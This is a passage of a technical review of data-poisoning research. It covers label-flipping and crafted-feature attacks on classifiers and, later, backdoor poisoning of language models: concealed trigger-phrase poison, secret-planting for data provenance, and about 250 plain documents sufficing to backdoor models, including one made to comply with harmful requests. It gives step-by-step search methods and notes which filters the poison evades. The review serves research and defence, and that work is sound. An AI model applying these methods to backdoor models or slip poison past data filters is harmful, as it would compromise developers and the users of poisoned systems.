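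Paudice and colleagues set the threshold η to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label among an example's neighbours always has at least half the votes, so every example takes that label regardless of its own. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the defended classifier did about as well on the breast cancer and spam datasets as one trained on clean data, and very slightly worse on MNIST. Without an attack, the defence raised the error a little because it also relabels genuine examples where the classes overlap. A higher threshold changes fewer genuine labels but also corrects fewer flipped ones.

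The victim needs a small trusted validation set to choose k, the number of neighbours. A larger k worked better against many flips, and a smaller k when there were few or none. The tests also used an attacker who ignored the defence. If the attacker flips a whole cluster of neighbouring points, the false labels can outnumber the genuine ones in the neighbour vote. Paudice and colleagues leave such coordinated attacks, and attackers who try to avoid detection, to future work.

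### Crafting features without solving the bilevel problem

An attacker can craft poison features without a hypergradient. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to solve the bilevel problem when the victim is a linear classifier. Their heuristic places each poison point where examples of one class are most densely packed and labels it as another class. A linear boundary can't separate the point from its many neighbours, so the model has to misfit either the point or its neighbours. Randomly flipped examples may land in sparse regions, where they affect the model less.

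The attacker measures density at a point x with

P(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h)

where the sum runs over n examples of the chosen class, and h is the average distance between pairs of them. The attacker builds each poison point as a weighted combination of a few randomly chosen images of that class, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on P. About 15 images are enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, so the search involves 15 or 30 numbers instead of 784 or 3,072. No model is trained at any stage, and the attacker needs only a separate sample of similar data.

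The researchers compared this with the 2012 attack on SVMs and a similar gradient attack on logistic regression. They used pairs of classes, with 400 training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the time in seconds to craft enough points for a poisoning ratio of 20 per cent. Each range covers two pairs of classes and two penalty strengths.

| Data | Victim | Gradient attack | Heuristic |
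|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVM | 123–168 | 11 |
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 261–460 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVM | 40–116 | 6–7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 | 7–9 |

The heuristic was about six times faster than the gradient attacks in the closest test and more than 2,600 times faster in the most extreme one. It did about as much damage, and sometimes more when the victim used a weak penalty. This result is more convincing because the gradient attacks had the advantage of using the victim's training data.

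In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the bilevel solution lies far from the dense region that the heuristic picks, so very different positions can do similar harm. But the heuristic may still be far from the best possible attack, because the gradient attack it matches may have stopped at a local maximum. Gradient Canceling later did far more damage to logistic regression than earlier gradient methods. The heuristic also depends on the victim being linear, and the researchers left other models to future work.

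### Deep networks and random labels

Random flips should harm a flexible network less than a linear classifier, because the network can bend its boundary around a mislabelled example. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by keeping all the correctly labelled images and adding copies with random labels. On MNIST, with 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one, a convolutional network was still 91 per cent accurate, while a single-layer network fell to about 40 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85 per cent with ten random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, with five for each clean one, an 18-layer network had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of images.

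With ten classes, 100 random labels for an image assign it to each class about ten times, and the clean label adds one more for the true class. The wrong labels roughly cancel out, leaving a weak signal towards the right answer. The network needs plenty of clean data to pick up this signal. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 clean images with ten random labels each, and about 10,000 with fifty.

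*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows, even when some labels are wrong. The result assumes that each label changes with probability p, that every wrong class is equally likely, and that p is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. Below that limit, which is 90 per cent for ten classes and 50 per cent for two, the true class is still the most common label.

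Mislabelled images barely affected ResNet-18 in the tests by Lu and colleagues. The survey by Zhao and colleagues calls deep networks highly susceptible to label flipping because they can memorise wrong labels, but memorising a wrong label for one image need not worsen predictions on others.

None of this protects a network against an attacker, and Rolnick and colleagues state that their noise is not adversarial. When they biased the wrong labels towards particular classes, the network stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one, which suggests a limit to the protection. They also found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding the same number of wrong ones. An attacker can avoid the cancellation by choosing flips that push the model in the same direction.

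### Turning harmful gradients into data

In distributed training, many machines compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them. Researchers have long known that a malicious machine can ruin the model by sending arbitrary numbers instead. Someone who can only submit data is more restricted. In the line example, an attacker needed ten points labelled −2 to produce a slope of −1, while someone who sends gradients directly could cancel the clean points' gradients with a single one.

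In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined how much of a gradient attack's power remains when the attacker can only supply training data. At every training step, their attacker reads the model's current weights, computes a harmful gradient from a separate sample of similar data, and searches for images whose own gradient is close to it. This search is called gradient inversion and comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct private training images. An image that produces the harmful gradient may not exist, because an image has 3,072 adjustable values and the network had 1.6 million parameters, whereas in the privacy attack the original image is a guaranteed solution.

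Of three gradient attacks they imitated, only one worked well as data poisoning against the convolutional network. Known as Little is Enough, it sends

average clean gradient − z × standard deviation

for each parameter, with z chosen to shift the server's result as far as possible. The shift stays within the natural variation between examples, which makes it hard to filter out. With poison making up 1 per cent of each batch of CIFAR-10 images, three out of four training runs collapsed to random guessing. Every poison point was a valid image, though not a natural-looking one. At 5 per cent, the attack also greatly reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum, a rule that discards gradients far from the others.

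Those runs used plain SGD, and the result depended heavily on the optimiser. Against Adam, which rescales gradients before each step, 1 per cent poison cut the best validation accuracy only from 67.1 to 66.3 per cent, and 20 per cent poison cut it to 62.1. Sending the harmful gradients directly reduced accuracy to 10 per cent even against Adam, so restricting the attacker to real images greatly weakens the attack.

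The 1 per cent is not comparable with the ratios in earlier attacks either, because this attacker supplies new points at every step, while an ordinary poisoner has to choose one fixed set before training starts. Over the full 50 epochs, this attacker could add about half as many distinct images as the clean training set contains. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now and present it as a worst case.

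### Choosing flips by their gradient

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, removed the attacker's ability to change images but kept its other powers. Their attacker reads the model's parameters and gradients in every round, has access to a share k of the batch, and may flip a share b of the labels in that share, so at most a fraction kb of the whole batch has a wrong label.

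The attacker wants the flips to turn the training step away from the direction that would lower the loss. In the line example at w = 0, using half the squared error, the clean points give a gradient of −5, so the slope rises. Changing a point's label from y to −y adds 2xy to the gradient. Flipping (1,1) adds 2, which only slows the rise. Flipping (2,2) adds 8 and makes the gradient 3, so the slope falls. The attacker can compare the two flips without retraining the model.

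For softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes, the rule is almost as simple. Let Δ_c be the part of the clean gradient that belongs to the weights of class c. Changing the label of example x from y to c is worth

Δ_c·x − Δ_y·x

to the attacker. The attacker finds the best c for each example and flips the labels with the highest positive values until the budget runs out. This is the best possible choice for a single step, because each flip changes the averaged gradient independently of the others. It may not be the best over a whole training run.

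The experiments used softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Flipping 5 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy or made training unstable, and chosen flips generally did more harm than the same number of random ones. For a fixed number of flips, the attacker did more damage when it could choose from more examples than when it could flip a larger share of a few. Replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean did not stop the attack. In those tests the flips did almost as much damage as the original form of Little is Enough, in which malicious machines send gradients directly.

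These results weaken the view that networks are robust to wrong labels, but they come from small networks and from an attacker who can read the model and choose new flips in every round. The paper suggests that someone without such access could train a surrogate, but doesn't test this. It remains unclear whether flipping 5 per cent of labels once in a fixed dataset would do similar harm to a large network.

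### The results side by side

The table gives test error in per cent, before and after poisoning where both figures exist. An empty cell means there was no matched test. No row has entries for all three of random flips, chosen flips and crafted features. The largest gap in the evidence is for neural networks, where none of these studies compared well-chosen flips with crafted images under the same conditions.

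| Model family | Victim and data | Budget | Random flips | Chosen flips | Crafted features | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SVM, artificial data, straight boundary | 20 of 100 labels | 1.8 → 1.9 | 1.8 → 21.8 | | Xiao, Xiao and Eckert |
| Linear | Hinge-loss classifier, MNIST 1 and 7 | 20% of labels | | 6 times the clean error | | Paudice and colleagues |
| Linear | Logistic regression, MNIST 1, 5 and 6 | 10 points, 1,000 training images | 2.0 → 2.1 | | 2.0 → 4.3 | Muñoz-González and colleagues |
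| Linear | Classifiers behind data filters | 3% of clean points (crafted) | | Smaller rise, weaker filters | Rise of 15 to 20 points | *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* |
| Kernel | RBF SVM, artificial data, curved boundary | 20 of 100 labels | 5.1 → 9.4 | 5.1 → 40.8 | | Xiao, Xiao and Eckert |
| Neural network | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3% of clean points | 5.0 → 5.2 (fixed rule) | | 5.0 → 10.5 | Lu and colleagues |
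| Neural network | Convolutional network, MNIST | 100 random labels per clean one | 9 | | | Rolnick and colleagues |
| Neural network | Two-layer network, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 5% of labels, chosen anew each round | Smaller rise | Clear rise | | El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi |
| Neural network | Convolutional network with SGD, CIFAR-10 | 1% of each batch, crafted anew each step | | | About 90 in 3 of 4 runs | Bouaziz and colleagues |

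## Crafting poisoned text for language models

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount the way they can change a pixel's brightness. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to an embedding, but a small step along that gradient almost never lands on another token's embedding. The attacker therefore has to search over sequences of whole tokens. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^1,200 possible sequences of 256 tokens.

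The gradient can suggest candidates for the poison point, but the attacker still has to test them. Suppose the poison point in the line example may only sit at x = 2, 3, 6 or 100. The hypergradient at x = 2 is 2.41, so a straight-line estimate ranks 100 as the best position, but the error on the clean points is higher at 6 (6.85) than at 100 (5.20).

Testing candidate poisoned texts by retraining is infeasible for a large language model. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text. Replaying a full training run gives exact gradients, but the attacker would have to repeat the run at every step of the search.

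### Hiding the trigger phrase

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) unrolled a single training step and used the gradient to choose replacement words for the poisoned text. Their attacker picks a phrase, such as a film title, and wants the model to err whenever the phrase appears. The phrase is a backdoor trigger, but ordinary users type it themselves, so the attacker never has to alter the test input.

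The simplest such attack adds negative reviews of the film with the label "positive". A victim who noticed the errors could find these reviews by searching for the title. Wallace and colleagues therefore wanted poison examples that had no token in common with it. Their search works as follows:

1. Start from a mislabelled example that contains the trigger phrase.
2. Unroll one training step on a batch that includes the example, and measure the attacker's loss on other sentences containing the phrase. Compute the derivative g of this loss with respect to the embedding of one token in the example.
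3. Score every token in the vocabulary by e′·g, where e′ is its embedding. Replacing the current embedding e changes the loss by about (e′ − e)·g, and e·g is the same for all candidates, so the lowest scores are the most promising.
4. Repeat the unrolled step with each of the 50 lowest-scoring tokens, and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
5. Continue until no token of the trigger phrase is left.

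As in MetaPoison, they averaged the gradient over several surrogate models trained from different random seeds and stopped at different epochs. The victim models used new seeds but the same architecture.

The first model attacked was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 67,439 examples to tell positive from negative film reviews. With 50 poison examples that named the film "James Bond: No Time to Die", the model classified all 100 negative test sentences about it as positive. With 50 concealed examples, it misclassified 49 of the 100. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

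The other two tasks were harder. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative text after the words "Apple iPhone". With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20 per cent of its continuations were negative. They also trained a German–English translation model to turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". More than 30 plain examples succeeded every time, whereas 150 concealed ones, some of them repeats, succeeded a little over 40 per cent of the time. The researchers had to let the concealed examples contain the word "coffee" even to get that result.

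The poison examples are also only partly concealed. One calls something "a big fat waste of time" but is labeled "positive", which any reader would see is wrong, and much of the poison text is not fluent English. But filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, worked poorly because many genuine reviews are oddly written too. The 622 most improbable of the 6,970 examples included only 18 of the 50 poison examples. Ranking examples by how close their embeddings were to those of the misclassified sentences worked better, finding 42 after 1,555 inspections, but the defender must already know the trigger phrase. Stopping training early also weakened the attack but lowered accuracy somewhat, and a victim unaware of the attack can't tell when to stop.

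Wallace and colleagues compared the concealed examples with plain ones and with an unpoisoned model, but not with examples whose trigger words were replaced at random, so the results don't show how much the gradient contributed to the 49 per cent. An attacker might have thought of "Microsoft iPad", one of the replacements for "Apple iPhone", without using a gradient.

### Teaching a model a secret

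*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient matching to pretraining to help text owners, such as publishers, detect whether a company has trained a language model on their text. The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. A model that gives the response after the prompt has almost certainly trained on the owner's data.

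Bouaziz and colleagues craft poison texts to match the gradient of the secret, which takes the place of the mislabelled target image in Geiping and colleagues' attack. The publisher could instead put the whole secret in the text, as a "canary", but the company could defeat this by stopping its model from repeating training text word for word.

To search over tokens, they use a continuous relaxation called Gumbel-Softmax. Each position in a poison text has one adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine a set of weights:

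weight of token v = exp((s_v + n_v)/T) / Σ_u exp((s_u + n_u)/T)

Here s_v is the score of token v, n_v is random noise, and T is a constant called the temperature. The weights add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings instead of a single token's embedding. A small change in a score produces a small change in the input, so ordinary gradient methods work. After 200 updates, the attacker samples a real token for each position, with probabilities set by the scores.

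In the line example, suppose only x = 2 and x = 6 are allowed, and p is the weight on 6. The blended position is 2 + 4p. At p = 0, the error rises at a rate of 4 × 2.41, or about 9.6, as p increases, so the attacker raises p. The best blend is at x = 5.85, where p is about 0.96, so a random draw then picks 6 about 96 per cent of the time. A search can also settle on a blend of two tokens that are each useless alone. The noise and a low temperature make this less likely because they push most of the weight onto one token.

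### What the secret test measures

Bouaziz and colleagues crafted 64 poison texts of 256 tokens for each secret, using a language model they had trained on clean data. They then trained new models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. In most experiments, the poison made up 0.003 per cent of the tokens. The publisher has to know that the victim is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and which tokenizer it uses to split text into tokens. To run the test, the publisher needs to see only the model's most likely next tokens, not its parameters.

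A randomly chosen response token has a 20 in 49,136 chance (about 1 in 2,500) of being among a model's 20 highest-ranked tokens. This gives an exact p-value, the probability that a model never trained on the data would do at least as well by luck. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value was about 10^−55.

That number measures how certain the publisher can be, not how thoroughly the model has learned the secret. If only five of the 20 response tokens reached the top 20, the p-value would be about 2 × 10^−13. The share of response tokens that reached the top 20 was 20 per cent for the smallest model, 80 per cent for the middle one and 100 per cent for the largest. It was 25 per cent in a separate test with the middle model and the same poisoning ratio, so the result can vary a lot.

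The poison texts transferred well between model sizes. On the smallest model, texts crafted on the largest one gave a p-value of 3 × 10^−11, compared with 8 × 10^−4 for texts crafted on a model of the same size. When the victim used a different tokenizer, 59 per cent of the response tokens still reached the top 20, but the p-value was no longer exact. Training on a further billion clean tokens did not remove the secret, but those tokens came from the same kind of text as before. Bouaziz and colleagues leave post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, to future work.

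Bouaziz and colleagues state that the secret shares no run of tokens with the poison texts, but their printed example contradicts this. The secret ends in "PA fulfil evolvedHop Walter", and the poison texts beside it contain both "PA fulfil evolved" and "evolvedHop Walter". The complete secret is absent, but the model could piece together its ending from these overlapping fragments. Other researchers had already planted such fragments by hand. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their method as far more efficient, but they didn't test that comparison. Their closest baseline places single tokens from the prompt and the response in random text. On the middle model it reached a p-value of 10^−4 at best, compared with 10^−14 for the crafted texts, so the optimisation does more than pair up tokens.

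The poison texts are also easy to remove. They read as gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The researchers did not try to disguise them. They also repeated the texts to reach the required amount, so a company that deletes repeated passages would probably remove most of the poison. The publisher must add the poison before releasing the data, so the method cannot protect text already published. In the first version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) also listed computation as a limit, because the publisher has to train a language model before crafting the poison.

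### A fixed number of plain documents

An attacker who doesn't mind stating the behaviour openly in the poisoned text doesn't need gradients. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many plain documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor. The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contains an excerpt of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens.

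They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. With three random seeds for each setting, they trained 72 models in total. They compared the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

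The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. In Anthropic's charts, they raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others, so the larger models were no harder to poison.

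A variation on the line example suggests why the amount of clean data might matter so little. In the original example, the flipped copy (2,−2) lowers the slope to 0.11 when there is one copy of each clean point, but only to 0.85 when there are ten. The variation adds a second feature z, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so the model predicts wx + uz. If the poison point has z = 1, the best fit is w = 1 and u = −4 however many clean points there are, because none of them contains the trigger. For the same reason, training steps on clean points do not change u. If the clean points hold w at 1, each step of size 0.1 on the poison point closes a tenth of the gap between u and −4, so how close u gets to −4 depends on the number of steps on poison points.

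Two further results from real models fit this picture. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. When they put many poisoned examples in one batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Other results fit less well. For example, further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, which would not happen in the line example.

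The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poison examples required. Bouaziz and colleagues saw a similar effect with crafted text. When they twice doubled the training data and halved the poisoning ratio, the share of response tokens in the top 20 fell only from 25 to 20 per cent.

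These backdoors are narrow, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training. They also do not know whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish.

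### How overall damage grows with the share of poison

A near-constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, but when the goal is to lower a model's quality on ordinary text, the clean data counteracts the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with ε, the share of training tokens that are poisoned. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing much more poison than a backdoor needs, and compared each with a matched clean model. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, where C and the exponent a changed with model size and training time.

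The exponent was generally not a whole number, which smooth models of training can't explain. In a smooth model, a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to ε². In the line example, doubling the weight of the flipped copy from 1 to 2 per cent of a point almost quadruples the rise in clean error, from 0.0013 to 0.0050.

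Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents from a linear regression on heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples are very large and carry much of the information. The victim limits every example to a maximum size τ. A low limit discards useful clean data, while a high one gives poison points more influence. Let q describe the tail, with a smaller q meaning more extreme examples. If the number of features grows in step with the number of examples, the damage is approximately

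Kτ^(−q) + Cετ²

where K and C are constants. The first term is the loss from discarding clean data and the second is the harm from poison. The best limit balances them, and the damage is then proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If there are far more examples than features, the exponent is 2 − 2/q instead.

For q = 2 these exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the share of poison a hundredfold would cut the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second, compared with ten thousandfold in a smooth model. The cases differ because a single poison point can dominate a feature when data are scarce and each feature appears in only a few examples, whereas clean examples dilute every poison point when data are plentiful.

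The argument is weaker for language models than for this regression. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit τ, because training has not yet settled the parameters along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. They acknowledge that this depends on modelling assumptions they have not established. Their comparison across model sizes is also flawed. Their formula gives about 20 billion training tokens for the largest model, but their table lists 39.9 billion, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from longer training.

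### Strength or concealment

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that some researchers use "stealthy" to mean that the poison is hard to detect, and others to mean that there is little of it. Optimisation could help with either, but the experiments on text support only a limited claim that it makes poison harder to detect.

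Plain text was stronger than crafted text wherever researchers compared them directly. Examples that named the film worked better than those that didn't, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that a canary was the most effective way to teach a model a secret. Their crafted texts seem to need fewer tokens than the gibberish backdoor, around 120,000 to 150,000 compared with 420,000. But getting a token into a model's top 20 predictions is much easier than changing everything the model writes after a trigger, so this is not evidence that crafting reduces the amount of poison needed.

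Crafted text evades a search for the trigger phrase or the complete secret, which would find plain poison immediately. It works less well against a quality filter, which the crafted texts failed completely. Plain documents full of random tokens might fail it too, but Souly and colleagues did not run such a filter. None of these studies optimised documents for the gibberish backdoor to test whether fewer than 250 would be enough, or whether fluent ones could pass a filter.
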